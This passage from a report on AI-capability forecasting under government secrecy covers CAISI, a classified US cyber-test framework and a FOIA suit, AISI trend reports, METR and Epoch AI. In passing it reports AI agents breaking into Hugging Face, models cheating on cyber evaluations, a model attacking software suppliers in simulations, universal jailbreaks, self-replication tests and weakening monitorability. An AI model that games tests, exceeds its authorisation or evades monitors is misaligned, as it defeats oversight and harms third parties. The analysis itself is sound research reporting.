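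The published figures do allow one indirect check. Suppose the same country's data centres used 7 terawatt-hours (TWh) in a year, with an average PUE of 1.6, which the Commission's March draft gives as the current European estimate. Their computing equipment then used about 7 ÷ 1.6 = 4.4 TWh. At full power all year, it would have used 8.76 TWh, so its average load was about 50 per cent. Large training runs keep chips busy day and night, so a rising load might be a sign of more AI, but it might also mean that operators had put idle servers to use. The result is approximate because the Commission weights its average PUE towards sites that use more energy, which makes the load look slightly lower than it is.

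The size categories are too broad to help forecasters much. The highest starts at 10 MW, while a cluster of 100,000 H100s, about the size that Biden's order targeted, would need around 130 MW. A forecaster could count the sites above 10 MW each year, but could not tell a giant AI cluster from a medium-sized cloud facility. The totals also cover only sites in the EU, so they miss any models that American developers train in the United States.

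Figures for individual sites would be far more informative. If a forecaster knew from company announcements that a site was built only for AI, then a would be close to 1 and the site's power would give a fairly good estimate of its chips. The Commission already holds these figures for hundreds of sites, so secrecy deprives forecasters of useful information, and it would deprive them of more if the other two thirds reported.

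## The United States in 2026: classified tests and an unpublished framework

Since President Trump revoked Biden's reporting order, US federal officials have learned about unreleased models mainly by testing them with the developers' consent. The public saw a few of the results until June 2026. Then the White House ordered a classified testing process for cyber abilities, and officials told the main civilian testing body to stop publishing. Officials have also refused to release the rules for developers' participation.

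### What CAISI tested and what it published

The civilian testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025. It reached testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, bringing the total to five developers.

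Under these agreements CAISI can test models before and after release, and experts from other agencies may take part. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Outsiders who test the public version of a model, with its safeguards on, may underestimate what it can do, so CAISI's results should be more informative than most public ones. But the Congressional Research Service points out that the first two agreements did not provide for transparency about the tests.

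In May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations, including some of models that had not yet been released. Some later accounts instead gave this as the number of evaluations published. For example, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) says CAISI published more than 40 evaluations before the halt.

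The real number was far smaller. In early June, the news list on NIST's website showed four published model evaluations. Two covered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the other two were tests that the US and British institutes ran together before a model's release. The list left out at least one more, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so CAISI and its predecessor had published at least five. There may be others not on the list, but probably not dozens.

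Fewer than five of the 40 evaluations may be public. NIST was counting evaluations that its agreements with developers made possible, and CAISI needed no agreement to test Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. If NIST left those tests out, the two joint tests with Britain may be the only public ones among the 40.

The reports on Chinese models were still useful to forecasters. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, combined the results into a single measure of capability, and found the model about eight months behind the best US models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

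With two such figures, a forecaster could compare how fast the two countries were progressing. If CAISI found a gap of five months in April 2027, the best Chinese model would match the American frontier of November 2026, so Chinese developers would have covered 15 months of American progress in 12 months. The gap would not show how fast American models were improving, because measuring that would require CAISI's dated scores for those models.

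CAISI therefore published the most about models that outsiders could test for themselves, and the least about unreleased American models, which outsiders could not test. The halt in June ended a promising series on China, but most of the information gap existed before then.

### The June executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, allows agencies to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not require them to publish anything.

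The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development is over the threshold. If it is, officials could have the model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get it. The developer and the government would choose these partners together. The order rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence for AI models.

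If the task length that METR measures keeps doubling every seven months, it grows by about 10 per cent a month (2^(1/7) ≈ 1.10), so officials who see a new model 30 days early are about 10 per cent ahead of public forecasters on this measure. Trusted partners may then get the model before the public does, and if the public has to wait three months in total, the officials' lead grows to about 35 per cent. That lead would hardly change a forecast for 2030. Early access would matter much more if the developer never released the model, because the public might then never catch up.

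The classified tests measure only cyber ability, so a model could make large gains in biology or AI research without raising its score. Unlike Biden's order, the new order does not require companies to report large training runs or computing clusters. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-teaming. Officials may learn a lot from the answers, but the order does not standardize them, and answers to different questions are hard to use to track a trend.

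Participation is also voluntary, so if the leading developer dropped out, the best score in the government's files could fall even while the real frontier advanced. Correcting for this would require knowing which companies had taken part, which an official might know but a member of the public who saw only the best score each year would not.

### The instruction to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes this as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees. The Standing names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials involved.

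The order does not mention CAISI or require anyone to stop publishing. A short pause was still defensible, because officials had to work out which results were sensitive before more came out. But the 60 days ended on 1 August, and CAISI had not resumed publishing by November.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the director of the White House science office. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) includes the text. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He also accepted much of the security case, calling the NSA's expertise "critical" and worrying about foreign governments stealing American technology. He asked only that officials let CAISI publish "to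 the extent possible".

Budd took the order to mean that the NSA director decides when to share test results with developers and researchers. The sentence about the director does come straight after the one on sharing, but it may refer only to deciding which models are over the threshold. If so, the other agencies that run the process might have a say in what researchers see.

In September Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports. By November CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, describes a weak organisation that has had no permanent leader since its last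 director resigned and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices.

Critics fear that this could lead officials to soften or bury findings that the AI industry dislikes. If the White House chose which results to publish, it might pick the flattering ones, and forecasters would have to treat them like a company's own announcements. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. With more money, the centre could repeat its tests on every major model, which could improve future trend data.

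Classification accounts for only some of the centre's unpublished reports. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's job is to "lead unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security. A forecaster could therefore request the unpublished reports under FOIA, and for many of them the agency might not be able to use Exemption 1, which covers classified information.

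The agency would probably rely on Exemption 4 instead. The forecaster could object that the centre's own staff produced the test scores, so they did not come from outside the government. The agency could answer that a score reveals something about a model the developer supplied in confidence, and after *Argus Leader* a promise of secrecy would support that argument. The argument is strong for an unreleased model and weaker for a model that anyone can now use. It fails for a Chinese model that staff downloaded from the internet, so the forecaster should probably ask for reports on such models first.

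### A framework that only companies have seen

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the administration had finished the voluntary framework on time. The official would not describe its contents. The next day several large technology companies went to Washington to review it, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it.

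Officials said they were keeping the framework secret for national security reasons and because it was still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). The second reason is hard to reconcile with the fact that they had just called the framework complete and were already showing it to the companies it was meant for. Still, agencies do revise finished rules, and The Daily Signal reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

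By then the government had affected when the public could use new models. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, which ran Biden's AI survey, used its export-control powers to send Anthropic a directive. Public access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stopped worldwide within ninety minutes, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the non-profit filed in its lawsuit over the framework. Mythos 5 came back first for unnamed trusted partners, and the bureau lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

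This matters for forecasting because researchers often date an ability by the release of the first model that has it. Suppose ability doubles every seven months, and a developer finishes two models 14 months apart, so the second is four times as capable as the first. If the developer releases the first at once but a government review delays the second by two months, the public sees a fourfold gain over 16 months and calculates a doubling time of eight months, even though progress has not slowed.

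If every model were delayed by the same amount, the whole curve would shift right and its slope would stay the same. The error comes from changes in the delay, so a forecaster would want to know when the government started reviewing models and how long each review took.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy requested records from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Treasury. The six-part request covered the framework and GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House announced in July, through which companies and agencies share information about software flaws. The group wanted to know the terms of both programmes, who took part and what legal authority the government relied on.

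The group asked for expedited processing because each new model is subject to rules the public can't see, and the information could be out of date within weeks. ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had few people to search for the records. The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security did not answer the request for expedited processing within the ten days the law allows. On 1 September the group sued in the federal district court in Washington.

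In its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), Protect Democracy also asked for a Vaughn index of anything the agencies withheld. In a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 appeals court case, an agency describes each record it is withholding and gives the legal ground. Without one, a requester has to argue about records without knowing what they are.

On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy cut its request to four categories:

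- the text of the framework
- records that gave AI companies the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE
- documents identifying the trusted partners
- records of the legal authority for both programmes.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this apparent progress as an agreement. But on 30 October ONCD answered for all four bodies and withheld all 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a blog post based on the letter and its index, gives the details.

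| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed | What a forecaster could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 | Which models the government reviews, and for how long |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 | Very little |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 | When models reached their first outside users |

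None of the records seems to contain the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although the group had asked for them.

### How strong the government's claims are

The government's claim to Exemption 1 is the most surprising. In October it argued that releasing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security", but the order classifies only the benchmarking process and describes the framework separately without calling it classified. The official who spoke to reporters on 3 August also reportedly said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy took this as an admission that the framework was not classified.

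There are innocent explanations. The official may have been speaking imprecisely, or someone may have classified the document after 3 August. Part of the framework might also repeat the secret threshold, but that would justify blacking out only a few lines. FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the secret parts, and ONCD's position is that it cannot release any part of the seven pages.

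The government has also applied Exemption 1 to emails that it sent to AI companies. Officials are not supposed to send classified information by ordinary email or to people without security clearance. Unless the recipients had clearance and the messages went over a secure system, the group has a good argument that the emails were not "in fact properly classified", as the exemption requires. But judges usually defer to officials on national security, so the group could still lose.

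The government based its Exemption 3 claim on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats. The claim makes some sense for material that companies submitted for security reasons, though a customer list is not obviously information about a threat. It is harder to see how the act could cover the framework, which officials wrote themselves.

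Exemption 4 applies only to the emails and letters about trusted partners. The government argues that it drew the partners' names from confidential customer lists that companies had given to ONCD. This is probably its best claim. Companies normally keep customer lists private, and the lists would count as commercial even under the Ninth Circuit's narrow definition because they show who buys a company's services.

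The claim is weaker for decisions about early access. A customer's name came from the company, but the decision to clear that customer was at least partly the government's. A court might treat that decision as the government's own information, as one court did with the terms of Federal Reserve loans. The government could reply that publishing the list of cleared partners would also reveal some of the developer's customers. That seems right for the names, but it does not justify withholding the date of each message, the name of a model that is now public, or the number of partners.

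Exemption 5 fits the draft executive order well, because it is a draft and includes discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The draft was also the only record the government offered on its legal authority, so if the exemption claim succeeds, the public may learn nothing about that authority from the suit.

Exemption 5 is a much weaker basis for withholding the framework. The privilege for internal deliberation protects discussion before a decision, but usually not the decision itself. If officials finished the framework on 31 July and now apply it, it is a set of working rules. They have also shown it to companies, which makes it hard to call an internal communication. The government has also claimed the privilege for presidential communications. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who filed his own FOIA request for the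 framework, told The Daily Signal that ONCD and the agencies involved "do not have executive privilege". A court may disagree if the document went to the president for a decision.

Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these claims by 6 November. On this evidence, Protect Democracy has a reasonable chance of getting at least part of the framework but a poor chance of getting the partners' names.

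### What a victory would give forecasters

Protect Democracy is suing to see the government's rules, but it told the court that it was not asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Even if it wins the whole case, the public will still not know how any model performed. Forecasters mainly need the test scores and the figures that developers hand over, such as training compute.

The rules could help outsiders indirectly. If the framework requires officials to run the same tests on each new model, outsiders would know that the NSA is building up trend data. If it requires developers to state their training compute, a forecaster could request those figures specifically instead of guessing which records to ask for. The figures would still be hard to get. The order calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms on access to models, so a developer could point to a promise of secrecy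 under Exemption 4 even if the NSA decided that nothing about its model needed to be classified.

The emails about trusted partners might be more useful than the framework itself, even with every name blacked out. Each email was presumably sent around the time a model was ready for outside users. If a forecaster could match the emails to models, they could measure the delay before each public release and correct the release dates for it.

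Officials sent the 28 messages in the index over 84 days, or one every three days on average. Many of the messages may have been about the same model, so the total doesn't show how many models were involved. But the index describes the messages as clearing partners for a covered model, and the first is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework. So officials were treating at least one model as powerful enough for special handling before they had finished writing the rules.

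Secret rules also make outside testers' work harder. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. Protect Democracy argues that researchers working on this kind of failure cannot tell whether the government's review already tests for it. They may spend months duplicating a federal test, or leave the failure untested because they assume the government has covered it.

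### The case for classifying cyber results

The administration has not explained in much detail why it classified the cyber tests, but there is a good case for doing so. Realistic tests of hacking ability need realistic targets and methods, and the NSA knows about techniques, and perhaps software flaws, that it could never put in a public benchmark. Classification lets its staff use this knowledge to build better tests than anyone outside could, and without it those tests might not exist.

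Secrecy also helps the tests stay useful. Once questions are public, they can end up in training data, and then a higher score may mean only that the model has seen the answers. Keeping the questions secret makes scores from different years easier to compare, which helps forecasters. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also adjust a model to score just below it and avoid review.

The results can be dangerous too. A detailed report on an unreleased model might show which kinds of systems it can break into before anyone has repaired them. Foreign intelligence services would also learn from it which company's model was most worth stealing, and Budd accepted that such theft was a real risk.

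These arguments justify different amounts of secrecy. The questions and the threshold may need to stay secret for as long as the NSA uses them. A list of weaknesses needs to stay secret until companies have fixed them. Neither argument is a strong reason to hide the overall score of a model that has been on sale for a year, since foreign governments can already test it themselves. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, made a similar distinction, telling The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

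If the best model scored 20 on the NSA's tests in September 2026 and 30 in March 2027, the agency could announce that the best score had risen by half in six months, without naming any model or describing any task. Forecasters would learn how fast American models were getting better at hacking, based on a test that no developer could have trained for. The announcement would reveal little to a hostile government, which surely knows already that the models are improving. Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes trends from confidential tests, so the idea is practical.

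The NSA might still refuse. A rival government could use even a bare growth rate to judge whether it was catching up, and an official will be blamed for approving a harmful release but probably not thanked for improving a public forecast. However, Trump's order already allows officials to share the assessments with outside researchers, so the agency would not need a new law or a court order to give them such a figure.

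## Britain's published trends from confidential testing

If the NSA published trends from confidential tests, it would be following Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested advanced models since November 2023. For two years AISI shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. On 18 December 2025 it released a public summary, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 models but does not identify which models or companies produced the results. The report is the clearest example so far of a government using confidential access to produce public trend data.

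### How AISI built its trend lines

The report covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025. Developers gave AISI access to them, in some cases before release or with safeguards that differed from the public version's. As with CAISI's tests, this access could reveal abilities that the public safeguards would hide.

Many of the charts show the best result so far. If three models come out in turn and score 30, 25 and 40 per cent, the line stays at 30 when the second appears and rises to 40 with the third. This is useful for forecasting the frontier, but it doesn't show how far behind the other developers are.

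Unless a caption gives a different number, AISI ran each task ten times with each model. A model that succeeded three times out of ten scored 0.3 on that task, and its overall score was the average across tasks. To estimate the uncertainty, AISI calculated a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. One chart, on self-replication, uses only 11 tasks. If the standard deviation were 0.4, the standard error would be 0.4 ÷ √11 ≈ 0.12, or 12 percentage points. The chart's rise of about 55 points is far too large to be noise, but a rise of ten points could be noise.

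AISI withheld the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. It dated each result by the model's first release, even when it had tested a later version of a model released before 2025. The later version was probably better, so some early models look stronger than they were on the date shown, and the progress after them looks smaller. AISI acknowledges that it may therefore be underestimating the pace of progress in places.

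### The results in December 2025

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of cyber task that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person more than an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Self-replication tasks | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Expert time needed to get past a model's safeguards | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

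For the cyber tasks, AISI used METR's method and experts' estimates of how long each task would take a person. It concluded that the length was doubling roughly every eight months, and called this an upper bound, so the true doubling time may be shorter. The rounded figures in the text are too imprecise for readers to check this rate. Going from 10 minutes to 60 in 29 months would mean a doubling every 11 months, while going from 5 minutes to 90 would mean a doubling every seven. Readers could measure the points on the chart and fit a curve, but they would still have to trust that the points are accurate.

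The self-replication tests measure skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud company. The best models were good at getting money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves and keep the copies running. An average of 60 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how often a model could complete the whole sequence. For example, a model with success rates of 90, 90, 40 and 30 per cent on four stages would average over 60 per cent, but if the stages were independent it would complete all four only about 10 per cent of the time.

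The result on safeguards is the hardest to interpret. AISI's experts tested two models for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of harmful request, and one model took about 40 times as long to break as the other. The UK government's press release for the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents this as an improvement between model generations. But AISI also found that protection varied widely between companies, and because it did not name the two models, readers can't tell whether they came from the same company. If they came from different companies, some of the difference may reflect how seriously each company took safeguards.

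### What the anonymous figures left out

The anonymised results still showed the direction and rate of change clearly. A forecaster could have learned from them alone that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year (2^(12/8)), and that their software and biology skills were rising too.

Readers can't link an unnamed point on a chart to the model's training compute or price. If the model were named, a forecaster who wants to know how much of the progress comes from larger training runs could look up Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute and the price its developer charges.

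AISI may not have known the compute figures itself. One of its charts plots how persuasive models are against the compute used to train them. AISI had been testing developers' models for two years, but it still used Epoch AI's public estimates for proprietary models whose true scale was unknown. The Commerce Department had also cited Epoch AI in 2024, but it had surveyed the developers as well. Access to a model evidently does not give officials the facts about how the developer built it, so AISI may have known little or nothing more about training compute than the public did.

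Outsiders also lost the means to re-analyse the results. METR, by contrast, names the models it tests and publishes its code and raw data on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), used these data to test METR's assumption that it knows exactly how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The time horizons themselves changed more, rising by 28 to 47 per cent when people's failed attempts were counted.

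That is reassuring for anyone who uses METR's growth rate, but nobody outside AISI could run the same check on the December figures. METR isn't fully open either. The blogger could not tell whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time, and asked METR for the data.

### Whether readers can guess the models

AISI plotted its results by model release date, and the release dates of famous models are public. The charts in the PDF edition of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) also mark some points as "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The first reasoning model was OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, so one plotted at that date is almost certainly OpenAI's. AISI had already announced in December 2024 that it had tested o1 with its American counterpart.

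Guessing which company's model a point represents is harder when companies release models close together. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in the same week of August 2025, and the time axes are labelled only by year. A reader could probably narrow a point from that period down to two or three companies, but not to one.

So the anonymity was weak for some of the record-setting models. That probably did their developers little harm, since a company with the best score usually wants people to know. AISI was more careful when identifying a model could hurt its developer. It said only that the two jailbroken models came out six months apart between 2024 and 2025. That vagueness seems right for security, because anyone who could identify the model that took ten minutes to break would know which one to attack.

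### What AISI has published since

The press release described the trends report as "becoming a regular publication", and AISI said it aimed to produce regular editions. A year later there seems to be no second edition. AISI has instead published a stream of separate studies, many of which name the models.

The most useful publication for forecasters is AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026. In February, AISI had estimated internally that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Over two years, a doubling time of eight months means growth of 8×, while 4.7 months means about 34×. Officials therefore had a very different estimate of the trend about three months before the public did. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends.

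Some of the change from 8 to 4.7 months may come from the different periods covered, because the newer estimate starts in late 2024 and the December chart goes back to 2023. The newer estimate also uses the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time instead of half the time. That probably matters less, since AISI's earlier estimate was 8 months at both success rates.

The rate also depends on how much work AISI lets a model do. For the May figures, AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, so that it could compare old and new models. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published that summer, the trend for models from the past year was about 60 per cent steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens. That would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three (5 ÷ 1.6). Newer models gain more from a larger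 budget, so a low cap understates their ability more. Forecasters need to know the cap before they use the rate, and should not compare rates with different caps.

By May the test was nearly too easy to measure further progress. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI has moved on to harder tests called cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest range in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never beat it. The improvement is large, but a forecaster cannot calculate a growth rate from it or join it to the older series, because the range is a new test.

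Other studies from 2026 cover different kinds of trend:

- NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from July, is a joint evaluation of a Chinese model and an exception to the halt in CAISI's publications. The two bodies found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models.
- In the same month AISI put two models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months in its internal tests of models from January to September 2025.
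- Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, used AISI's tests of unreleased models to track how easily monitors can catch an AI agent misbehaving. Many of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind on its broader measure of capability, so two governments' estimates for the same model can differ by several months. A forecaster who wants to know whether China is catching up should follow one government's estimates over time instead of mixing the two.

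### How much METR had already published

The best test of what AISI's access added is to compare its growth rates with METR's, which anyone could read.

| Source | Tasks and period | Doubling time | Public since |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Mostly software, 2019–2025 | 7 months | March 2025 |
| AISI | Cyber, 2023–2025 | 8 months at most | December 2025 |
| METR | Mostly software, since 2023 | 4.3 months | January 2026 |
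| METR | Mostly software, since 2024 | 2.9 months | January 2026 |
| AISI | Cyber, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | May 2026 |

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), nine months before AISI's report. The faster rates come from METR (2026), which re-tested 14 models on a larger set of tasks. METR published these rates shortly before AISI made its internal estimate of 4.7 months, so a forecaster who followed METR already had good reason to think that progress had sped up. That forecaster probably lost very little by not having AISI's figure during the three months when only officials knew it.

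Public forecasters rely on METR's series. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a forecast that the best models would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after its predecessor. The forecaster had the public data and still expected slower progress, so secrecy did not cause the error.

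AISI's figures were still useful. Evidence of similar growth is stronger when it comes from two groups using different tasks, although these two are not fully independent. AISI copied METR's method, METR now runs its tests on AISI's software, and both test many of the same models. AISI can also fill gaps in METR's coverage. When METR updated its page in May 2026, it had no estimate for GPT-5.5, which AISI had already tested.

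The report added the most information in areas that METR's series does not cover. In one AISI experiment, people without a scientific background tried to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used advanced AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan as those who had only the internet. AISI also had some of the AI-written instructions tested in a laboratory. Few outside groups have the money, laboratories and security for such work, and forecasters of biological risk have few other sources.

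Both organisations now have difficulty measuring what models can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, and METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable. AISI found in July that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, which can inflate scores if testers miss it. More access to unreleased models would not solve either problem.

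### Extrapolation and voluntary access

AISI wrote that its trends report "should not be read as a forecast", and extrapolating from it would have underestimated later progress. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, could complete 16-minute cyber tasks 80 per cent of the time. If that length had doubled every eight months, it would have reached about 35 minutes by the end of June 2026. AISI's estimate for the best models that summer, with the same cap on tokens, was roughly two hours. The comparison is rough because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model on these tasks when it came out, but the error is in the direction that AISI's "upper bound" implied.

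The series also depends on developers choosing to cooperate. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. If the leading company stopped cooperating, AISI could still test that company's public models, but their safeguards might block the most important tasks. As with the NSA's voluntary tests, the company's absence could then look like a slowdown in AI, especially on charts that don't name companies. AISI could guard against this by publishing how many developers gave it access each year, which would reveal nothing about any model.

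Publishing results that name specific models does not seem to have stopped developers from cooperating with AISI so far. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. Just over two months later, AISI published results for that model and its successor with their safeguards disabled, which it could hardly have obtained without OpenAI's help.

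## What independent researchers can work out for themselves

AISI had early access to models, but when it needed the training compute of closed models, it used Epoch AI's estimates, which anyone can download. If officials rely on outsiders for such a basic figure, secrecy may hinder forecasters less than it seems. Outsiders are good at estimating how many chips developers use and how much they spend, but they know much less about what happens inside the companies.

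### From power to chips

In September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the computing power available to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the inputs for each developer and every intermediate result, so readers can change an assumption and see how the estimates change. The estimates cover the chips a developer uses rather than those it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, while Google rents out many of its own to other companies.

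OpenAI is the easiest case because it has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a plausible mix of Nvidia chips for each year and uses their specifications to convert that capacity into H100-equivalents.

| End of year | Power OpenAI disclosed | Estimated H100-equivalents | Power for each |
|---|---|---|---|
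| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 | 2.0 kW |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400,000 | 1.5 kW |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | 1.1 kW |

The last column is the second column divided by the third. OpenAI's electrical power roughly tripled each year, but its computing power quadrupled because newer chips do more work per watt. A forecaster who converted the 2025 power figure at the 2023 rate of computing power per watt would get 950,000 H100-equivalents, just over half of Epoch AI's estimate.

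Epoch AI compares chips by the number of 8-bit operations they can perform on paper. Real performance can differ from the specifications.

Spending offers a second way to estimate the same number. The press reported that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If its capacity grew at a steady percentage rate from 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, it averaged about 900,000 over the year. Running all year, that many chips would supply 7.9 billion chip-hours, so the reported spending works out to about $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI found that plausible rental prices led to a broadly similar estimate. This check would detect an error of a factor of three, but prices vary too much for it to detect one of 20 per cent.

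Chip sales limit how much computing power all AI developers can have between them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and news stories as its evidence for sales. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI's share of the running chips was therefore between 11 and 14 per cent.

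### What a credible interval covers

Epoch AI publishes a 90 per cent credible interval with each estimate, which is a range with a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value under its model. The researchers assign probabilities to the possible values of each uncertain input. A computer picks one value for each input, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, the middle result is the central estimate, and the interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

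Suppose the power figure could be wrong by 10 per cent and the power needed for each H100-equivalent by 20 per cent. In the worst case, the errors add up to about 30 per cent. But if they are independent, they will rarely both be large and in the same direction, so the simulation gives a range of about 22 per cent either way (√(10² + 20²) ≈ 22). For a central estimate of 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the range is roughly 1.3 to 2.1 million.

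The interval covers only the uncertainties that the researchers modelled. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that are probably missing from OpenAI's total. Epoch AI thinks including them would add about 25 per cent, and at most 50 per cent. Whether to include them depends on how the total is defined, and a confidential report to a government would have the same ambiguity unless officials had settled the definition in advance.

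The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The figure for its capacity, 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, is a rival's guess from an internal OpenAI memo. That is more than 70 per cent of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was just over 40 per cent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending rose late in the year, which would explain why its annual bill was small relative to its December capacity.

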